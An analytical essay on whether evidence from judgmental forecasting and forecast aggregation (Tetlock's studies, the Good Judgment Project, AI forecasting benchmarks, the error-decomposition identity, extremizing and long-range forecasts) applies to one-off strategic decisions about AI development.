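# Whether evidence from forecasting and averaging applies to one-off decisions about AI strategy

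## The forecasting record and the decisions it is used to guide

Judgmental forecasting is using human judgment to put probabilities on future events. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied it by collecting large numbers of these forecasts, scoring them once each question resolves (its answer becomes known), and comparing how well different people and methods did. They have repeatedly found that combining several people's or models' forecasts into one (aggregation), for example by taking the mean or median, usually beats relying on a typical single forecaster.

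Some writers apply this result to decisions. They reason that if combining many views predicts better than relying on one, a person facing a hard choice should also combine many views and distrust any single argument, however strong it seems. That inference is harder to justify for strategic choices about artificial intelligence, because they look so unlike the questions researchers studied.

### From accurate forecasts to better decisions

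Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the inference in a 2014 GiveWell post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which he wrote to explain how GiveWell compares very different uses of money. In the post, sequence thinking means reaching a decision through one model of the world. The thinker breaks the problem into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. Cluster thinking means approaching the decision from several separate perspectives, noting which option each one supports, and weighing the results against one another. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a rough observation that similar plans have gone badly.

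Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does basic research toward space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. These cuts leave one eight-thousandth of the original figure, but the space charity still comes out ahead because the number of possible future lives is so large. The cluster thinker makes the same calculation but treats the result as only one weak point in the space charity's favour, and chooses the vaccines because of the expert opinion and the track record. Under this method, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another carries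 no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

The post gives several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. One is that a long chain of reasoning fails if a single link is badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up to have one's body frozen after death depends on ten propositions, each of which he considers 50–80% likely, and the case fails if the right figure for just one of them is 1 in 100,000. Another reason is that effects nobody has thought of may outweigh the ones people have considered. The reason most relevant here is empirical. Karnofsky holds that cluster thinking is closer to "empirically effective prediction methods", which combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. For support, the post quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the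 claim that group forecasts tend to beat individual ones and that the better individual forecasters imitate a group in their own thinking.

This argument has a gap, because Silver and Tetlock measured the accuracy of beliefs, while Karnofsky stresses that his claim concerns "better decisions" and not "correct beliefs". He adds that a cluster thinker often reaches a decision without settling any belief except the belief about what to do. The charity example produces no probability of space colonization, so a forecasting tournament would have nothing to score. Dan Gardner, a journalist, and Tetlock take a similar step from accurate beliefs to better decisions in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). They write that humble habits of thought lead to better calibrated probabilities and so should help people put more realistic odds on "policy bets". That may well be right,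 but the evidence in their essay is about the probabilities.

None of this refutes cluster thinking. Karnofsky's other arguments do not depend on forecasting research, and his claims for cluster thinking are fairly modest. He recommends it for making the final choice among available options, but prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and for understanding a subject deeply. He even thinks sequence thinking is the scarcer of the two. But his appeal to forecasting is the argument backed by data, so it matters how widely those data apply.

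### Scores, calibration and the value of a forecast

Researchers usually grade a probability forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the eight that happened and 10% to the two that did not would get a better score of 0.01, for distinguishing between them. Calibration and Brier scores both need many questions to be informative. On a single question, the observed frequency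 can only be 0% or 100%, so the result cannot show whether 80% was a good estimate.

Such scores are more closely linked to good decisions than Karnofsky's critics might expect, under certain conditions. Suppose someone must decide whether to guard against an event. Guarding needlessly brings a loss of *c*, and failing to guard when the event happens brings a loss of 1 − *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Expected loss is lowest if the person guards whenever the event's probability is above *c*. Now suppose the person follows a forecast *p* across many such choices, with *c* spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the person goes wrong whenever *c* is above *p*, and the average loss is (1 − *p*)²/2. If it does not happen, the person goes wrong whenever *c* is below *p*, and the average loss is *p*²/2. In both cases the average loss is half the Brier score.

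So a better score means better decisions for someone who faces many choices with evenly spread stakes and already knows what acting will achieve. For a single choice, scores and decision quality are much less closely related. If guarding against an event is worthwhile when its probability is above 20%, forecasts of 40% and 70% lead to the same action although their scores are far apart (0.16 and 0.49 if the event does not happen), while forecasts of 18% and 22% lead to opposite actions although their scores are almost the same.

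### Expert Political Judgment

The older of the two large bodies of evidence is Tetlock's study of expert forecasters, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 had collected 82,361 forecasts from them. Gardner and Tetlock put the number of forecasts at about 28,000. The two counts probably describe the same data, with the larger one counting each possible outcome separately. A typical question asked the expert to assign probabilities to three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

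Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed everyone. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that experts barely did better than informed non-experts, if at all.

Popular accounts turned this into the claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock has since rejected that reading, writing with Karvetski and colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show it. The experts did slightly better than chance. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book by Collins, adds that they also beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates by a wide margin, and that the format helped random guessing because all three options were sensible. The study's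 main questions resolved in one, three or five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that it did not show forecasting further ahead to be futile either, since it had no data directly on that.

The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock sorted them into two groups, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes made the more accurate forecasts. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The foxes' greater accuracy is the finding closest to Karnofsky's argument, and Karnofsky acknowledges that foxes and cluster thinkers overlap. However, the finding is a correlation, since Tetlock did not assign anyone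 to think like a fox.

Collins reports that the foxes' average forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, and that the two averages were about equally accurate. The hedgehogs' extreme mistakes largely offset one another. So a decision-maker might get most of the benefit by consulting several people who each follow one model to its conclusion, without anyone having to become a cluster thinker.

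The other result concerns scenarios, a common tool in strategy. Tetlock asked some experts for the chance that Canada would break up, then asked again after splitting the question into many detailed paths involving elections, referendums and recessions. Probabilities that had summed to 1 now summed to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. After the experts adjusted their figures to sum to 1, the foxes' accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level, so open-mindedness reduced accuracy when the task listed many vivid possibilities.

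### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and with no prize at stake, so the study measured typical performance and did not show how good forecasting could get. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested this in four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as who would become president of Russia or whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won each year. Its thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

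The first two years of the tournament are the best documented. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes 2,246 people who began the first year, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and 199 questions that stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. That average is the typical forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) in most of the work people now cite as the science of forecasting.

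The project's great strength was random assignment. Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which included looking at how often similar events had happened and averaging estimates from several sources. Some worked alone and others in online teams. At the end of the first year, the researchers took the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, and placed 60 of them in five elite teams. The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average, although skeptics had expected them to, as lucky winners do. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants, Tetlock and other project members also found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time."

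The second-year scores from Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, for questions that stayed open at least a month, show roughly how large the differences were. The project scored each yes/no question by adding the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both answers, so scores could range from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
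|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did far better than everyone else in the tournament. But in a question's first week, they were only about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week, when much of the news was in. Even on questions that lasted a few months, forecasting near the end improved accuracy roughly as much as being among the best forecasters did. Someone making a strategic decision can seldom wait until the outcome is that close.

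Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, break down the project's advantage. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10%, training for about 10%, and teams or prediction markets for about 10%. Better statistical aggregation added 35% over an unweighted average. The best combinations outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and they were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

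The benchmark in that 60% figure was already an average of many people's forecasts. The project started with plain averaging, and its biggest single gain came from departing from it. The winning formula took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then raised it to a power, which usually pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The reasoning is that people who hold different pieces of evidence are each too cautious given what the group knows as a whole. For example, with forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 71%. Squaring those odds, an exponent chosen only for illustration, raises the forecast to about 85%. The formula also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past accuracy or greater effort.

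Much of this method depends on resolved questions, which the project needed to estimate the exponent, weight its forecasters and identify the superforecasters. Training and teamwork are easier to apply to a new problem, but they were among the smaller gains. An adviser who cites the Good Judgment Project to support pooling opinions on an unprecedented choice therefore seems to be relying on the method's reputation while leaving out the parts that produced the largest gains.

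Mellers and colleagues reasonably present the tournaments as evidence about *unique* events, such as Assad's fall from power. Forecasters put useful probabilities on hundreds of such events, so a lack of precedent does not by itself make an event impossible to forecast. The forecasting itself was repeated, though. The same people answered many questions, received scores and adjusted, and good and bad luck had room to even out.

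The largest recent study, *The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), supports the same conclusion. It draws on about one million resolved prediction-market contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, and finds that market probabilities were highly calibrated overall. However, some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Markets can be well calibrated across a million contracts and still be poorly calibrated on the few that matter most for a given decision. The study also covers only contracts that resolved, and strategic questions often do not resolve.

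### AI forecasters join the record

Until recently, this literature was about human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The benchmark's questions are either generated automatically from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, or taken from prediction platforms. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

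The institute's main caveat was that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*. It said the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although teamwork and updating are much of what makes superforecasters good. It also noted that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, gives some support to the concern that models copy these prices. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 scored significantly below the market price, and after correction for the number of tests none scored significantly above it. On such questions, a system can match skilled humans partly by reading the market price, which already aggregates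 other people's judgments.

A second comparison, which avoids the stale baseline, comes from FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. AI forecasting programs (bots) and professional human forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. The gap was already down to 1.25 points in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals were winning every season by a large margin was out of date.

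A more relevant result for aggregation, from the same summer, is that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The spring tournament had shown how a large team can score badly. Metaculus took the median of the bots' yes/no forecasts for teams of different sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew past ten, then levelled off at about fifty. Adding bots helped only while the added bots were good, and Metaculus knew which were good because it had ranked them on a separate set of questions that had since resolved.

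This result does not refute cluster thinking, which does not require counting all perspectives equally. Karnofsky would give a weak perspective little weight. But the weights are harder to set for decisions about AI strategy. Metaculus could take them from a leaderboard, and no leaderboard exists for perspectives on whether to build a more powerful AI system. GiveWell's version relies on a judgment of how robust each perspective is, which is roughly how likely it would be to survive further thought and information.

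In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) accepts that AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, but argues that making forecasts useful for decisions is the harder problem. To act on the probability of one outcome, a decision-maker often also needs to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the alternatives compare. De Neufville hopes that AI systems will provide this information, since they can answer follow-up questions cheaply. They may, but the benchmarks showing that AI forecasters are close to the best humans do not test this ability.

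### What sets AI strategy apart

Strategic choices about AI differ from the tournament questions in three ways. People make each choice only once, so good and bad luck don't even out. The results arrive slowly or not at all, so there are no scores for picking the better advisers or tuning a formula for combining their judgments. And an action may have the opposite of its intended effect, whereas typical tournament questions are only about whether something will happen, not what an action would change.

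An AI laboratory might have to decide whether to delay training its next model so that safety research can catch up. It will make that decision only once. If it delays and no disaster follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the delay prevented one. The delay might also let a less careful competitor take the lead, and so increase the danger the laboratory wanted to reduce.

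## What averaging guarantees when there is only one question

Part of the case for averaging applies even to a question that is asked only once. If the laboratory asks several advisers for a probability, the squared error of their mean forecast will be no larger than the average of their individual squared errors. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever the outcome.

### The error identity

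Let *f*₁ to *f*ₙ be the advisers' forecasts, *m* their mean and *y* the true value. Then:

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). Each member's error is the mean's error plus the member's distance from the mean. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(*m* − *y*)(*f*ᵢ − *m*), where *m* is the mean, *y* is the outcome and *f*ᵢ is the member's forecast. Across the group the cross terms add up to zero, because distances above the mean cancel distances below it, so the members' average squared error is the mean's squared error plus the variance. Since a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error.

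Suppose five advisers estimate the risk that releasing a new AI model will lead to a serious accident within a year, and that the right figure, given all the evidence, is 30%.

| Forecast | Distance from 30% | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 points | 0.0841 |
| 2% | 28 points | 0.0784 |
| 5% | 25 points | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 10 points | 0.0100 |
| 40% | 10 points | 0.0100 |
| Mean of the five: 13.6% | 16.4 points | 0.0269 |

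The advisers' average squared error is 0.049 and the variance of their forecasts is 0.0221. The difference is 0.0269, the squared error of their mean forecast.

In practice nobody observes the right figure, only whether the accident happens. The identity still holds with *y* equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) use this form for AI forecasters in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. If the accident happens, the advisers' average Brier score is 0.7686 and the mean's is 0.7465. If it does not, the scores are 0.0406 and 0.0185. Averaging improves the score by 0.0221 either way, because the gain depends only on how much the advisers disagree.

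The economist Charles Manski's 2010 paper *When consensus choice dominates individualism* quotes a 1989 review that called the evidence for combining forecasts "virtually unanimous", and points out that the regularity follows from a theorem, Jensen's inequality. The theorem covers any convex loss, meaning any measure of error whose graph never curves downward, so that the loss halfway between two forecasts is at most the average of their losses. Squared error and absolute error both qualify. This helps Karnofsky's argument in one respect, because the claim that a plain average beats a typical judge doesn't depend on tournament results and so carries over to one-off forecasts about AI.

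### How weak the benchmark is

The mean in the example is still less than half the right figure, and two of the five advisers came closer. The identity compares the mean with the average member, so it implies nothing about the best one. In expectation, the average beats deferring to a member picked at random (see the blog post *Aggregating for accuracy*, 2022), but few decision-makers choose their advisers that way.

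Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in *The Error of Crowds* (2007), against people who used the identity to argue for intellectual modesty. Yudkowsky notes that the identity would still hold if one used the experts' weights in pounds as estimates of the price of oil. It therefore doesn't show whether a group knows anything. Yudkowsky thinks the real issue is whether someone who keeps their own opinion is like a randomly selected member of the group. Someone with good reason to think they are better informed than the others can accept the identity and still decline to average.

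The identity also holds for weighted means, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves, provided that the same weights apply to the forecasts and to their errors. Suppose a decision-maker would pick one of five advisers with probability 60% and each of the other four with probability 10%. A mean with those weights does at least as well, in expectation, as picking one adviser that way. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, conclude that a weighted combination is almost always preferable to selecting the single best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. A decision-maker who is unsure whom to trust therefore has a reason to combine opinions, even on a single question.

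But the identity holds for bad weights as well as good ones. If the adviser who said 1% gets 90% of the weight and the others split the rest equally, the combined forecast is 2.6%, with a squared error of 0.0752. That is lower than the weighted average of the advisers' squared errors (0.0797), as the identity guarantees, but nearly three times the squared error of the plain mean.

The arithmetic also doesn't settle which kind of average to take. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that each standard scoring rule has its own matching average. The plain mean matches squared error. On a yes/no question, the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, is matched by the geometric mean of the odds. In the example, this geometric mean gives 6.6%, about half the plain mean. The median is 5%, and it is guaranteed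 only to be at least as close to the truth as at least half the members are. Lopsided sets of forecasts like this one are common in estimates of AI risk, so the choice of average can matter more than the decision to average at all.

### Errors the members share

If all five advisers had relied on the same mistaken report, their mean would contain the mistake in full. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between people. A standard formula shows how quickly this limits the benefit of a larger group. Suppose each forecaster's error averages zero over the long run and has variance *s*², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of size *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the mean:

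*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 0.20*s*² | 0.01*s*² |
| *r* = 0.6 | 0.68*s*² | 0.604*s*² |

If forecasters' errors are independent, going from five forecasters to a hundred cuts the variance of their average by 95%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it cuts the variance by 11%, and no number of further forecasters can bring it below 0.6*s*². A hundred such forecasters are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such equivalences and found that the value of adding sources can fall very quickly. If the whole group also has a constant bias, the expected squared error is the variance plus the square of that bias. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), a machine-learning paper, gives a fuller version of the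 formula that includes this term.

People who forecast AI progress read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so a high correlation between their errors would not be surprising, but a decision-maker cannot see it from the forecasts. With five forecasters and *r* = 0.6, the average member's expected squared error is *s*², the mean's is 0.68*s*², and by the identity the disagreement among the forecasters accounts for the other 0.32*s*². The decision-maker sees only the disagreement, so close agreement among advisers may mean that they are all nearly right or that they have all made a similar error. In the example, had the right figure been 60%, the five forecasts and their variance would have been the same, but the squared error of the mean would have been 0.2153 instead of 0.0269.

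A group can therefore be "wise" in the technical sense without being very useful. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people bet on sports results after receiving information that biased them. The crowd still beat its individual members in every condition, but it was not particularly accurate.

### Decisions with nothing in between

The guarantee depends on a convex loss function, and a yes-or-no decision does not have one. Suppose the laboratory should hold back the model if the risk of an accident is above 15%, and the right figure is 30%. The advisers who said 20% and 40% would correctly hold it back, but a laboratory that followed the mean of 13.6% would release it.

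In the previous section's set-up, a needless precaution loses 0.15 and an accident without the precaution loses 0.85. Choosing wrongly therefore adds an expected loss equal to the gap between the right probability and the threshold, which is 0.15 here. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) gives the same formula. Three of the five advisers would choose wrongly, so picking an adviser at random would add an average of 0.09. Following the mean adds the full 0.15, so averaging does worse on this decision than picking at random.

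The result depends on where the threshold lies:

| Hold back if risk is above | Right decision | Advisers deciding rightly | Decision based on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Hold back | 3 of 5 | Right |
| 10% | Hold back | 2 of 5 | Right |
| 15% | Hold back | 2 of 5 | Wrong |
| 25% | Hold back | 1 of 5 | Wrong |
| 35% | Release | 4 of 5 | Right |

The mean does worse than the average adviser at every threshold between 13.6% and 30%, and at least as well everywhere else. It does better over all thresholds combined, as its better Brier score implies. But a laboratory making one decision faces only one threshold, and the identity doesn't guarantee that the mean will do at least as well as the average adviser there.

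One can object that the example assumes the right figure is 30%, which a laboratory would not know. If the laboratory thinks each of the five advisers is equally likely to have the right figure, its own probability should be 13.6%, and it should release the model. Relative to the best choice in each case, releasing has an expected loss of 0.06, and holding back has an expected loss of 0.074. Robin Hanson, in reply to Yudkowsky, suggested much the same procedure of averaging the group's probabilities and then choosing the action with the highest expected value. This is a good reason to use the mean, but I don't think it provides a guarantee.

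That reason depends on judging that all five advisers deserve equal trust, and people in disputes about AI strategy usually disagree about whether they do.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, consider a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is on its own but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed whatever the correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, the decision-maker should follow the single best source and ignore the rest. This standard is cautious, and it assumes knowledge of each source's reliability, which usually comes from a track record. With more actions, using several sources can guarantee a higher payoff. For example, suppose an investor decides separately whether to buy each of two assets, and each of two sources is better informed about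 a different one. Using both sources guarantees a payoff of 2.6, against 2.3 from one source alone.

Some strategic choices do allow intermediate actions. Manski shows that the guarantee extends from forecasts to actions when everyone has the same goal, every intermediate action is available, and returns diminish. The mean of the actions people would choose separately then does at least as well as those actions do on average, whatever the facts are. In Manski's medical examples, patients can exercise at any intensity between low and high, but a surgeon must either repair an organ or replace it. Choosing what share of a laboratory's budget goes to safety research is more like choosing how hard to exercise, while deciding whether to release a model is more like the surgeon's choice. A delay in training can have any length, but its returns may not diminish smoothly. With half the delay, the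 laboratory might lose its lead and still not finish the safety work.

### What only many questions can show

The identity compares only the simple mean with the average group member. Most of the stronger claims for aggregation are about reliability and, unlike the identity, depend on repetition.

One such claim is that the average beats nearly everyone in the group. The average forecast of Tetlock's hedgehogs, for example, outperformed 95% of them. Similarly, climate scientists have found that the mean of many climate simulators often outperforms every one of them. Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, explains this by the number of data points. At any one location some simulator probably comes closer than the mean, but it is a different simulator each time, and each has large errors elsewhere. Over many locations these errors add up for the individual simulators but mostly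 cancel in the mean. The effect is weaker when the simulators share a large bias. It cannot occur on a single question, where the mean can rank anywhere except last, unless all the errors are equal.

Claims that a particular group or set of weights is good also need a track record to support them. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five AI models, using 113 resolved questions from a 2025 tournament. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out worsened the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts resembled the others' least. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened the score by less than 0.1 points. The differences are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals,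 so the ranking matters more than the figures. Without the resolved questions, nobody could have told whether a model that differed from the others was useful or just wrong.

The same difficulty arises with human advisers. The formula for correlated errors gives an AI laboratory a reason to seek out people who disagree with its staff, but the laboratory cannot tell from one decision whether those people disagree because they know something the staff don't.

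### Pushing the average toward 0 or 1

The Good Judgment Project's winning method included extremizing, which moves a combined forecast further toward 0% or 100%. One reason to do this, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 98% has far more room to err downward than upward, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. The other reason is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence.

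An example with a coin of unknown bias, based on a model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), shows how the second reason works. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely. Each sees two tosses, both heads, and correctly gives a 75% chance of heads on the next toss. If they watched different tosses, they saw four heads in four tosses between them, and the right combined forecast is 83%. If they watched the same two tosses, it is still 75%. Both people forecast 75% in either case, so the forecasts alone aren't enough to work out the right adjustment. The paper also finds that when experts share enough information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average.

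They also argue that the adjustment should move away from the base rate, the probability one would give before seeing any particular evidence, rather than from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. The five advisers' mean of 13.6% should therefore move up if the base rate for accidents of this kind is 5%, but down if it is 25%. An event without precedent has no agreed base rate, so even the direction of the adjustment is in doubt.

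Applying the Good Judgment Project's kind of formula anyway can make the combined forecast much less accurate. The geometric mean of the advisers' odds corresponds to a probability of 6.6%. Squaring those odds (the exponent is again only illustrative) gives 0.5%, which is lower than any of the five advisers' forecasts. Its squared error is 0.087, which is larger than any adviser's. The guarantee for averages doesn't apply to a combined forecast that falls outside the range of the individual forecasts.

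Extremizing can still be worthwhile in tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in a model of forecasters with different information, a small push toward the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt. The paper suggests that this partly explains extremizing's success on large sets of questions. Someone with five hundred questions benefits from a method that helps somewhat more often than it hurts, and can use the resolved questions to tune its strength. Using it on a single question means relying on an assumption about how the advisers got their evidence.

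A decision-maker can collect some information about that without waiting for any outcome. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes asking each person for a forecast and for a guess at the others' average forecast. The combined forecast is three times the mean forecast minus twice the mean guess. If the five advisers, whose mean forecast is 13.6%, expected the others to average 10%, the combined forecast would be 20.8%. The idea is that people's guesses about one another mostly reflect what everyone knows, so the gap between forecasts and guesses points toward what only some of them know. This corrects for giving shared evidence too much weight. It doesn't help when the shared evidence is misleading and nobody in the group knows better, because the forecasts and guesses then agree and the formula leaves the mean forecast unchanged.

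## How accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

The guarantee for averages holds at any forecasting range, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. A laboratory that wants to know where a delay would leave it in ten years needs advisers who can forecast that far ahead with some accuracy, and very few researchers have checked whether anyone can.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The best evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's study of experts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

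In each survey, participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. In 1997, participants also considered 40 cases in which a border might change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They left out questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, changes occurred in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

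The table shows Brier scores for experts, meaning people who reported having worked or published on the topic, and for the other participants, who were also highly educated.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Always forecasting that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
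| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The third column is a demanding benchmark because it shows the score of someone who knew in advance how many changes would happen, though not where. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew that number.

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. Expertise made no clear difference on borders, where the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092.

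Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Part of this growth arose because more things change in 25 years than in five, and a forecaster can score well by answering 0% every time when almost nothing changes. Comparing forecasters with the benchmark allows for this. On borders, forecasters' scores were about a third better than the benchmark at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth better at 25. The nuclear experts were still twice as good as the benchmark at 25 years. So it was possible to forecast some things 25 years ahead, but people with similar credentials had lost most of their advantage on borders by then.

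### Near misses and small numbers

A forecaster who puts 40% on something that almost happens gets no credit for it. To test how much their results depended on luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. Treating Iran as a nuclear state from 2008 slightly increased the nuclear experts' lead over non-experts, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons, everyone's error rose sharply, but the experts still led by 0.36. For forecasts about borders, experts and non-experts scored about the same when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan was assumed to have seceded.

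In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better on their 10- and 25-year forecasts (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). If someone had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). The actual outcome had a probability of 89% on the experts' figure and 82% on the non-experts', so it is only weak evidence that the experts had the better estimate, favouring them by a ratio of about 1.09 to 1.

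The nuclear results also depend on very few events. The analysis covers 126 combinations of candidate, survey year and horizon. Only ten count as changes, five from Pakistan and the rest from India and North Korea. The significance tests treat all 126 as separate cases, so they probably make the experts' lead look more secure than it is.

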